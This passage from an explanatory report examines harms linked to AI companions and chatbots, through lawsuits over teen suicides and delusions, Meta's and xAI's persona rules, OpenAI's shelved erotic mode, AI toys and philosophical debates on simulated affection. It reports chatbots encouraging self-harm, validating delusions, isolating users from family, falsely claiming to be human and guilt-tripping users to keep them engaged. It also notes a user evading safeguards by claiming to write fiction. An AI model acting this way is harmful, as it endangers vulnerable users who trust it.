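The settlement terms are not public. The settlement doesn't show who was right, because companies settle even weak claims to save legal costs, as well as settling strong ones to avoid a verdict. Evidence that a trial might have made public may also stay private. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages because the company called them trade secrets.

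### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released an unredacted complaint in October. The state alleges that chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve and injure themselves in conversations from 2025 (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). It is seeking damages and stronger legal protections (BriefTea, *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit*).

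Character.AI had announced safety updates after Garcia sued in late 2024, so if Kentucky's account is accurate, those updates didn't solve the problem. The company has since added more measures, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour. That is mildly reassuring, but a reporter's test is different from a distressed teenager's long conversation with a familiar character.

### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

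Lawsuits over general-purpose assistants now outnumber those over dedicated companions. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

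OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its court filing, the company said he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform. It also said he got around warnings by claiming to be writing a character, he broke the terms of use, and ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

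The earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what effect ChatGPT had, though a product can make an existing danger worse. The hundred referrals can support either side, because they show that a safeguard was working but also that the software repeatedly detected signs of a crisis and the conversations continued. The argument about the invented character is weaker, because fiction is one of the most common uses of a chatbot and a safeguard that stops working whenever someone mentions a story won't protect many people.

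In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. The suits are still at an early stage; the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

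Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and introduced dark ideas he hadn't asked about. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count is weak evidence, since both words are common in discussions of ancient philosophy. A more serious allegation is that when he asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT kept the conversation going and romanticised death.

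The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Florida brought a similar case in June.

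The eight states' suits may be easier to win than the families' because claims about misleading statements depend less on proving what caused a particular death. But they share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight independent ones.

### Meta's internal rules

The clearest admission by a company is an internal Meta document, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. It set out what Meta's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One rule allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Another prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Staff from Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the document.

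Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

Most of the behaviour described in the lawsuits could have emerged from training without anyone intending it. In this case, however, a large company had written in a document that its chatbots could flirt with children, and several departments had approved it. The document doesn't show how many children had such conversations or what happened to them.

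Reuters also reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman assured him that she was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries. The chatbot's false claim to be human put him in danger because he believed it, even though the chatbot hadn't encouraged him to hurt himself.

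### How a conversation can feed a delusion

Several plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a second suit, Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A Californian with bipolar disorder also says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

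The way language models work makes this plausible. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the car outside his house is watching him. A chatbot inclined to agree treats this as a reasonable worry and asks what else he has noticed. He comes back with more signs and says the chatbot saw the pattern too. The model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, which now contains the same claim from both sides. After 200 messages, a reply that rejected the idea would contradict nearly everything before it. If the chatbot has a memory, the belief carries over into later conversations.

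The man's mistake is to treat each agreement as new evidence. In probability terms, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by *L*, which is how much likelier that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false:

odds after *n* agreements = starting odds × *L*ⁿ

If the chatbot would agree whether or not he is right, *L* is 1 and its agreement should not change the odds. But if he assumes each agreement is twice as likely when he is right as when he is wrong, *L* is 2, and a belief he first gave a one-in-a-thousand chance reaches about 50% after ten agreements and 99.9% after twenty. This calculation only shows how quickly uninformative agreement can raise the confidence of someone who trusts it. Real delusions are not arithmetic errors, and someone who is psychotic may be certain from the start.

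Most people seem to discount a chatbot's flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann found for everyday decisions. Those who don't may get little help from safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 can become less reliable in long conversations. A friend in such a conversation would eventually get bored, become alarmed or check whether the person's claims were true.

Delusions can also endanger other people, as Adams's death shows. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs and keep the account blocked while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.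 The order didn't settle whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### Who is most at risk

Children may find it especially hard to remember that a chatbot is a machine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. This can happen even to people who know they are talking to a machine, as it did to Weizenbaum's secretary. Freire and colleagues also cite research in which children readily attribute beliefs and desires to animals, and talk about clouds as if they had intentions. A chatbot that says it loves them gives them much more reason to see a mind than an animal or a cloud does.

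Teenagers also have less experience of relationships to compare a companion with. Zhang and colleagues cite research on human relationships that found abuse during childhood or adolescence damaged people's ability to form healthy ones later. They suspect that an abusive or endlessly agreeable chatbot could do the same, but nobody has followed children long enough to find out.

Parents may not see the danger, particularly when a child starts using a chatbot for homework, as Adam Raine and Mathias Habib did. Habib's father told Focal News, "We felt that our son is totally safe."

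Isolated people often have nobody around to notice when something is wrong. Friends who see someone every day will probably offer a second opinion on a strange idea, and they may notice if the person stops sleeping. If someone talks only to a chatbot, it can become both the source of a belief and the only check on it. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT deepened his isolation by suggesting that it understood him better than his family did.

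People in crisis are at risk because they may ask for the opposite of what they need. Someone who feels hopeless may want the chatbot to agree that things are hopeless, and a system trained to please users will tend to agree. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges only in the simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. Suicidal crises are often brief, so a conversation that keeps someone away from other people for even one night can matter a great deal.

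Much of this is inference from how people and chatbots behave, since researchers have rarely measured the risk in these groups directly. The plaintiffs also aren't a representative sample of the people harmed. A teenager's death is more likely to lead to a lawsuit when parents can bring one and have saved conversations to show a court. An isolated adult may die without anyone ever looking at the chats.

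### Cause or coincidence

A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides, because some users of any popular product will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If those users resembled the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have used it in the week before they died.

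The same arithmetic doesn't show that the companies are blameless. If ChatGPT raised the risk by just 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, which is more than twenty times the number of coordinated suits, yet the increase would be too small to notice in national statistics. A 1% reduction would prevent about as many deaths, but nobody could identify the people it saved. Chatbots may well raise the risk for some people and lower it for others.

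In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of planning suicide, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second figure is not surprisingly high, since schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. These estimates show how many people in crisis are talking to ChatGPT, but not how many of them would have been well without it. The number in crisis is a strong reason to have good safeguards, whatever the cause.

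Even a reliable estimate of the overall risk wouldn't settle an individual case. If a product multiplies the risk of death by *R*, the share of deaths among its users that are due to the product is:

share due to the product = (*R* − 1) / *R*

With a 1% increase, *R* is 1.01 and the share is about one death in a hundred, but the statistics don't show which one.

Chat records can sometimes provide better evidence, because they show what the chatbot wrote and when. They might show that it gave someone information they didn't have, or talked them out of telling a parent. It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. In the Raine case, the parents quote messages in which ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother, while OpenAI points to messages in which he says he had reached out to people and they ignored him. Both accounts could be accurate. Suicide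 usually has several causes, and a chatbot can be one of them without being the main one.

### What data would settle it

One useful study would recruit people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt or a first episode of psychosis and, with their consent, compare their chats from the week before the crisis with their chats from earlier weeks. If flattering or discouraging replies were unusually common just before the crisis, that would be some evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. Each person's history and personality stay the same, so they can't explain the difference. But a person who is getting worse also writes different messages, so the researchers would need to check whether the chatbot's replies changed before the person's messages did.

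The order of events is especially important when judging whether a chatbot contributed to a delusion. Someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot all night, so heavy use could be a symptom rather than a cause. Dated messages could show whether the delusion came before the long conversations or grew during them.

The best evidence would come from experiments that only the companies can run. They already test new versions on randomly chosen users, and they could track what happens to them as well as how long they stay. It would be wrong to give anyone a version believed to be dangerous, but a company could compare two safeguards that both seem acceptable.

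If such a test counted deaths, it would need about 19 million people in each group for a year to reliably detect a 10% difference, at a rate of 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Only a few companies have that many users. Hospital visits for self-harm are far more common than deaths, so a test that counted them would need fewer people, but the company would need a lawful way to link its accounts to medical records.

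Companies could release some simpler data now, such as how often their software flags a user's message as suicidal, how the chatbot replies, and how many of those users are still talking to it an hour later. These data wouldn't prove what caused a particular death, but they would show how often a chatbot goes along with a suicidal user, which the lawsuits and Reddit posts can't.

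## What do sexual and entertainment products add?

Many of the people in the lawsuits had come to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. Some products aim at something simpler, such as arousal or a good story. These could be safer, because a story or game ends, and users can put it away without feeling that they have abandoned anyone. But companies often sell arousal and a relationship together. These products also raise their own problems, including children's access to sexual material and the use of real people's faces and voices.

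### Ani and the affection score

The best-known sexual product from a large AI company is Ani, an animated woman who talks aloud with users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's website exposed the instructions behind Ani and other characters, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. In an unofficial copy of Ani's instructions, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, the model has to play a girlfriend who is "CRAZY IN LOVE", codependent and extremely jealous. It is supposed to start explicit talk itself most of the time, and to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic because the question would feel unnatural.

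The manipulative farewells on other apps may have been unplanned, but if this copy is accurate, somebody at xAI deliberately wrote jealousy and dependence into the character. Some users presumably enjoy a jealous character, as readers of romance novels do. The rule against checking whether users are comfortable is harder to defend, since asking takes one sentence and could reveal that someone doesn't want the scene.

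The app also scores the user's relationship with a companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on tests of Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, describes relationship levels that rise when the user spends time talking to the companion or does things it "likes". Keeping up a "streak" unlocks clothing for the character. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, a weak source because it is a software vendor's blog post, puts the affection score between −10 and +15, with five levels and exclusive animations at the highest.

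Japanese dating simulators have used affection points for decades, but unlike Ani, they have finite scripts and eventually end. Ani's score also turns engagement, which companies normally track internally, into something the user tries to raise.

Common Sense Media found that the companions sent push notifications inviting users back to sexual scenes, and compared themselves with users' real friends. It campaigns for children's safety and tested with accounts for ages 13 to 17, so its results show what the features do, but not how many adults come to depend on them. xAI may have a good commercial reason to keep these features. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relays a report that sexual uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, though that figure isn't limited to Ani.

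### The case for letting adults choose

OpenAI relaxed its rules in February 2025 to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Fortune (2025). That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to how society treats R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its description of how its models should behave, similarly aimed to give users as much autonomy as is safe and to avoid paternalism.

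There are good arguments for letting AI products write sexual content for adults. Adults can already buy erotic novels, and a written scene needs no performer who could be coerced or filmed. Someone who is housebound, bereaved or unsure of their sexuality may want to explore it privately, with no risk of pregnancy or exposure. Fiction also depends on the freedom to show things that nobody would endorse, and a filter that blocks every scene of sexual violence would block a survivor's novel about it too.

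Demand for adult content remains even when the big AI companies refuse to offer it. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) cites a finding from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that about one in five American adults have chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partnership. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that she expects smaller, less corporate firms to take over the market. These firms may well have weaker safeguards and face less scrutiny.

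The comparison with films works well for a story that an adult asks for, but less well for Ani, which sends users notifications the next day and expresses jealousy. Most of what is worrying about Ani would remain if the sexual content were removed, and erotic fiction doesn't need streaks to keep most of its value. Altman seemed to recognize the temptation in August 2025, when he said he was proud that OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar", his example of something that would "juice growth" at the expense of the company's long-term goal.

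### Why OpenAI shelved its erotic mode

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's erotic mode in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed it in January (The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*). They feared emotional dependence, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had died by suicide after bonding with ChatGPT.

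OpenAI also faced an engineering problem. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a large risk to the company's reputation. The size of that risk had just become clear to them when Grok produced child sexual abuse images at users' request.

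The plan also depended on keeping children out. OpenAI estimates users' ages with a prediction model rather than checking everyone's identity documents, and at one point the model classed about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, so:

minors classed as adults = 100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

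That figure counts everyone who could have opened the feature, whether or not they would have. To get it down to even 100,000, OpenAI would have to cut the error rate to 0.1%. The company replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

A company can reduce this error by treating anyone of doubtful age as a child, but this locks out more adults until they prove their age another way. Identity documents are more accurate, but they attach a legal name to someone's erotic conversations, and Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown that a company may one day sell its chat records.

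Grok's app relied on users to report their own ages, and its website didn't ask for an age at all. Teenagers who gave their real age could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. But Common Sense Media's testers found that in long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions, with sexual content.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's erotic mode had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper column Crítica. OpenAI has said it wants to do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In August it began moving every user it can identify as under 18 to a separate version of ChatGPT, which is supposed to avoid romantic language and never imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*,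 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested that version too and found that its guardrails didn't work as promised.

### Consent and escalation

The argument from adult freedom covers people who choose to take part, but not the people whose bodies or voices go into the product. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that xAI required female employees to hand over recordings of their faces and voices to train Ani. The contract let the company use their likenesses commercially with no time limit. Some of the women were worried, but xAI treated the recordings as part of the job, and consent given to keep a job isn't worth much.

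Users found that they could ask Grok's account on X to undress people in photographs, mostly women and girls, without their consent. By early January 2026 such requests averaged nearly 6,700 an hour, according to a Bloomberg figure that Common Sense Media cites. xAI first put image generation behind a paid subscription and then restricted edits of real people, but the testers could still make revealing fakes fairly easily with a free account.

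Users of sexual chatbots can also lose control of a scene. Some Replika users said stop during a sexual advance, and their companions continued. Whether it matters that the character itself can't consent is a separate question, which comes from the moral debate about sex robots.

OpenAI's staff also worried that users would become compulsive and drift towards increasingly extreme material. A novel's contents are fixed, but a chatbot writes each scene on request, so a user who is getting used to one kind of scene can have a stronger one immediately, and a model trained for engagement might suggest one before the user asks. This is plausible, but there is little evidence, because the large trials of companions didn't test erotic chat. Users may just as well get bored, or find out what they like and stick to it.

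### Staying in character

Role-play works when the player can forget about the machine for a while. A model playing a detective spoils this if it keeps stopping to explain that it is a language model. Benchmarks for role-play models score how well they stay in character, and developers write their instructions with the same goal. For example, xAI told the model behind Ani not to talk or behave "like an assistant".

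But an assistant's habits include pointing out that someone may need help. When a user writes that he wants to die, the reply that fits the story can be the opposite of the one he needs. For example, the chatbot Sewell Setzer used was staying in character when it asked him to come home.

Stepping out of the story whenever death comes up would cause a different problem, since fiction is full of it. Suppose players write 10,000 scenes about suicide, and in ten of them the player is in real danger. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

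interruptions = 9 + 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 509

Fewer than 2% of the interruptions reach someone in danger. The numbers are invented, but false alarms will usually outnumber real ones when danger is rare. Players complain and engagement falls, which gives the company a reason to make the detector less sensitive. It should probably leave the detector as it is, because 500 spoiled scenes matter much less than nine people in danger.

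The software could also make interruptions less disruptive by pausing the story, asking in a plain voice whether the user is talking about themselves or the character, and carrying on if it is fiction. People who act out scenes together similarly use a safe word to stop everything at once. Users won't always answer truthfully, as OpenAI's account of the Raine case suggests, so the software shouldn't stop checking permanently once a user says it is fiction, especially when other messages mention the user's own school or parents.

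Someone attached to a character may also feel rejected if a hotline notice suddenly replaces its usual voice. The character could instead stay warm while urging a user to wake his mother, but he would still be taking advice from a fictional person. A company could compare the two approaches fairly safely, since both direct the user to help. Some companion laws exempt video game characters, which mostly avoid this conflict if they can talk only about the game.

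### Toys that talk back

AI toys are stuffed animals or small robots that send what a child says to a language model, which another company may have built for adults. Nobody can expect a four-year-old to say whether she is playing a character when she talks to one.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, examined four AI toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One couldn't stay online long enough for a full test. The worst was Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and matches and how to light a match, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The group found that guardrails generally weakened as conversations went on, and that some toys acted dismayed when the tester had to leave, much like the companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

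The testers were adults trying to find failures, and three working toys are too few to estimate a failure rate. A small child is unlikely to bring up fetishes but might well ask about matches.

FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales after about a week of review and testing. That is a short time to fix behaviour that appears mainly in long conversations.

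AI toys also collect what children tell them. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that the toy company Bondu had left more than 50,000 chat transcripts open to anyone with a Google account. Bondu fixed the problem quickly after researchers reported it, but a child who confides in a stuffed dinosaur is unlikely to know that the conversation is being stored.

### Feeds that make their own content

An ordinary video feed ranks what people have already made. If *S*(*u*, *x*) is the predicted engagement of user *u* with video *x*, the feed shows:

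*x*\* = argmax *S*(*u*, *x*), over *x* in *C*

Here *C* is the catalogue of everything people have uploaded. A feed that generates content replaces *C* with *G*, everything the model can make. If *G* includes everything in *C*, the highest predicted score stays the same or rises. But the video with that score isn't necessarily better for the viewer, because the more candidates a system can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that its score overrates.

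A catalogue of videos also gives viewers some unplanned protection, because a person made each video and thousands of others may have seen it and complained. If a model makes a clip for a single viewer, nobody else sees it, so a harmful pattern would be hard to spot. Williams and colleagues' chatbots were hard to catch for much the same reason, since they gave bad advice only to vulnerable users.

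Even ranking by engagement can give people things they say they don't want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the platform's engagement algorithm picked for them in February 2023 and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but not its political ones.

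The researchers then re-sorted the posts by what each user said they wanted to see. The resulting selection was less angry and less hostile to the other side, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from those they agree with. The experiment ranked posts that people had already written, whereas a generator trained on the same engagement signal could write angry posts itself.

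AI video feeds haven't got that far. Meta launched one called Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI followed days later with the Sora app. In both, users typed a description, the model made a clip, and the feed ranked the clips much as any other feed would. When Sora launched, Altman wrote that most users should feel, looking back after six months, that it had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would change or close the app if they didn't. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, but for a different reason. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* reports that the company wanted to concentrate on work such as robotics, and The Next Web adds that Sora used a lot of computing for the revenue it brought in.

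The cost of video is probably a major obstacle to a fully personal feed, though it may not remain one for long. Something like a personal feed already exists in text, since Chai picks each reply for a single reader based on predicted engagement.

### More songs than listeners

Songs are much cheaper to generate than video, and people generate a great many of them. The music streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1–3% of streams.

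In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, typically played by bots to collect royalties. If the same share held in 2026, people listening to these tracks would account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. The large number of uploads shows that songs are cheap to make and that a few people hope to be paid for them, but it isn't evidence of demand from listeners.

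The low share doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music, because Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and any new song competes with decades of older ones. By contrast, a service that owned a music generator would have good reason to recommend the generator's songs, since it would owe no musician royalties on them.

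## Is it wrong to sell simulated affection?

AI companions, unlike song generators, act as if they care about their users. Philosophers were debating whether anyone should sell simulated affection well before language models made it convincing. They mostly wrote about robots, such as mechanical dogs, furry toys and sex dolls with a few moving parts. Their arguments apply fairly well to chatbots, and some are stronger when applied to them.

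### Comfort that rests on a false belief

Around 2000, Sony sold a robot dog called AIBO, which it advertised as "not a toy" but a companion with real emotions and "a friend for life". Some roboticists hoped that such machines could comfort lonely old people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, called this goal misguided and unethical.

Sparrow argues that a robot dog only imitates what a real dog gives its owner. A real dog has experiences of its own, so it can share a walk and be glad when someone comes home. He reasons that an owner who gets the comfort of a pet from a robot must believe, at some level, that the robot is glad too, which is false. He also holds that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He grants that this duty is weak and that some self-deception does people good, but he thinks the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to devote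 time and energy to a worthless relationship.

Sparrow considers the owner more foolish than unethical, and directs his moral criticism at the maker. In his view, a company does wrong if it intends people to become attached through a false belief, and perhaps even if it only foresees that they will. He doesn't object to robots as toys, and considers a robot dog that brightens an elderly relative's day to be on a par with a television or a spinning top.

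Sparrow anticipated the obvious reply that users know what they are talking to. He thinks that if someone loves a robot as she would love a dog, while admitting that it is a machine, her feeling can only reflect a mistaken belief that she holds subconsciously. This is hard to test, because his evidence for the hidden belief is the feeling itself. People also cry over characters in novels without believing that those characters exist. American soldiers in Iraq presumably knew that Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot, was a machine, but they held a funeral for it with a 21-gun salute, as the philosopher John Danaher recounts in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

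In a thesis on friendship with robots, Ruby Hornsby draws a more useful distinction between users who believe they are friends with a robot and those who only imagine it. She argues that the believers are deluded while the others are playing a game, and that each case raises its own ethical concerns.

But people may drift from one to the other. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes introducing thirty children to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children tried to comfort it. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how the robot worked, including the long list of instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

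Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist who has studied people's relationships with computers for five decades, felt the same pull. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) recounts how ChatGPT played her dead mother, drawing on Turkle's memoir. She found the replies sentimental and full of clichés, and she knew that nobody was there, but she couldn't look away and asked why her mother had left her father.

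Neither story shows that anyone's beliefs changed, but there is some evidence that they can. In the British trial, a month with a warm chatbot made people slightly more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious.

Design can make the confusion more or less likely. Elder (2016), writing about robots for elderly patients, advises designers to avoid machines that might fool people. She approves of Paro, a robot seal, because people rarely meet real seals and are unlikely to mistake it for one. A chatbot that texts like a boyfriend is more likely to fool people, since most adults have exchanged thousands of such messages with humans. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) retells a story from Turkle's new book about an eight-year-old in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone. He regards them as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by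 phone.

Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against companies that encourage the false belief, especially in children or people with impaired judgement. Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", is hard to defend against it. The argument is much weaker against a company whose adult customers enjoy the pretence and can drop it when they like.

### Nobody there to care back

Turkle's own objection would remain even if every user were perfectly informed. She argues that a relationship depends on what both parties feel, and that people who bond with a robot are acting out both halves. People sometimes do this with a cold or withdrawn person too, but that person could respond. Turkle said in Laine Perfas's interview *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026) that even after the best conversation, ChatGPT "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself".

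Turkle's most striking example is Richard, a former colleague severely disabled in a car accident. Some of the staff at his rehabilitation centre had hurt him on purpose, and one had dragged him by his tubes. He told her that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred that person, because she "had a story" and he could find out about it.

Other people in the same paper would choose differently. Jonathan, a 74-year-old who kept a robot doll in his nursing home room, wished it were a bit smarter. He would rather tell his problems to a robot than to a person who might criticise him. For Turkle, this preference illustrates the problem. Cooperman reports that she thinks other people's needs, warnings and bad moods are what build a bond, and that children who grow up with a perfectly attentive chatbot may never learn to give anything back. Teachers have told her that some pupils already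 struggle to put themselves in another child's place. This is weak evidence about chatbots, since phones or the pandemic could also be the cause.

In their paper on human-AI relationships, Kirk and colleagues consider reciprocity largely irrelevant. They argue that the relationship matters because the user perceives it as one, since one-sided relationships between people also affect behaviour and wellbeing. They are probably right about the effects, but Turkle is asking what is worth having. A man whose wife has only pretended to love him for thirty years may have been as happy as any other husband, but most people would still think he had missed something important.

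This is a good reason to want more from life than an artificial companion, but a weaker reason to stop anyone from selling one, because Jonathan loses a friend by talking to a doll only if the doll takes a friend's place.

### Whether behaviour is enough

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) argues that robots can be friends in the fullest sense. His earlier IEET essay sets out the reasoning. Aristotle distinguished friendships of utility, friendships of pleasure, and a higher kind in which friends share values and make each other better people. Philosophers often say that the higher kind requires shared interests, honesty, equality, and time together in varied circumstances. Critics conclude that robots can't qualify because they have no inner life to share.

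Danaher replies that nobody has access to a human friend's inner life either, so people judge their friends by how they behave. He sees no reason to treat a robot differently if it behaves just as a good friend does. He thinks today's robots fail only because they don't yet perform well enough.

Kindness can be good evidence that a friend cares about you but poor evidence that an AI companion does. Suppose that someone who cares about a friend has an 80% chance of still being kind after ten years, and someone who doesn't care has a 1% chance. With these invented numbers, ten years of kindness makes the odds that the person cares 80 times higher. A company trains its AI companion to write affectionately, so the companion will do so whether or not anything in it cares. Both chances are then close to 100%, and the kindness barely changes the odds.

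Danaher could answer that caring is nothing more than behaving this way. In that case the wife who pretended for thirty years really loved her husband, which is hard to accept.

Current AI companions also fail Danaher's test when judged only by their behaviour. Several apps make users feel guilty when they try to end a conversation, and a friend who did that wouldn't meet the honesty condition. Danaher asks how a robot that served its manufacturer at the user's expense would differ from a human friend who betrays someone. It might not differ much, but people usually stop calling someone a friend when they find out he has been making money from the friendship.

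His more modest argument is better. Even if robots can't be friends of the highest kind, they can still provide pleasure or help, as a tennis partner can without sharing the other player's deepest values. The games are just as enjoyable if the partner lies about his job. Ryland, in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, similarly treats friendship as a matter of degree, and argues that people can already have some friendship with robots without deception.

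Danaher adds the condition that people keep the different kinds of relationship separate in their minds. Companies make this harder when they market a limited kind of companion as a soulmate. He also takes seriously the worry that easy relationships with robots could make people shallower with their human friends, though he thinks critics overstate it. He suggests robots might even help by taking over some of an elderly person's care, so that visitors can be friends instead of nurses.

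### Love, sex and practice at treating people as things

David Levy, who began in computer chess, welcomed robot partners in his 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots*. He dedicated it to "Anthony", a student in one of Turkle's early books who had tried having girlfriends but preferred computers. Levy told Choi in *Humans Marrying Robots?* that there were "loads of Anthonys" who couldn't form satisfying relationships. When asked whether a person who wanted to marry a robot was deluded, he replied by asking whether it isn't better to have a robot that acts lovingly than to be "lonely and sad and miserable", according to Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot*.

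This argument is strong if the alternative is loneliness, but it doesn't apply to someone who would have met a partner if the robot hadn't been so convenient.

Levy also expects robots to feel genuine love one day, and would take loving behaviour as a sign of it. Sullins (2012), in *Robots, Love, and Sex*, replies that people are bad at judging whether love is genuine, even in each other. He cites research in which people believed a declaration of love even though it came only after pleading. Engineers will therefore find it much easier to build a machine that convinces people it loves them than one that actually loves them.

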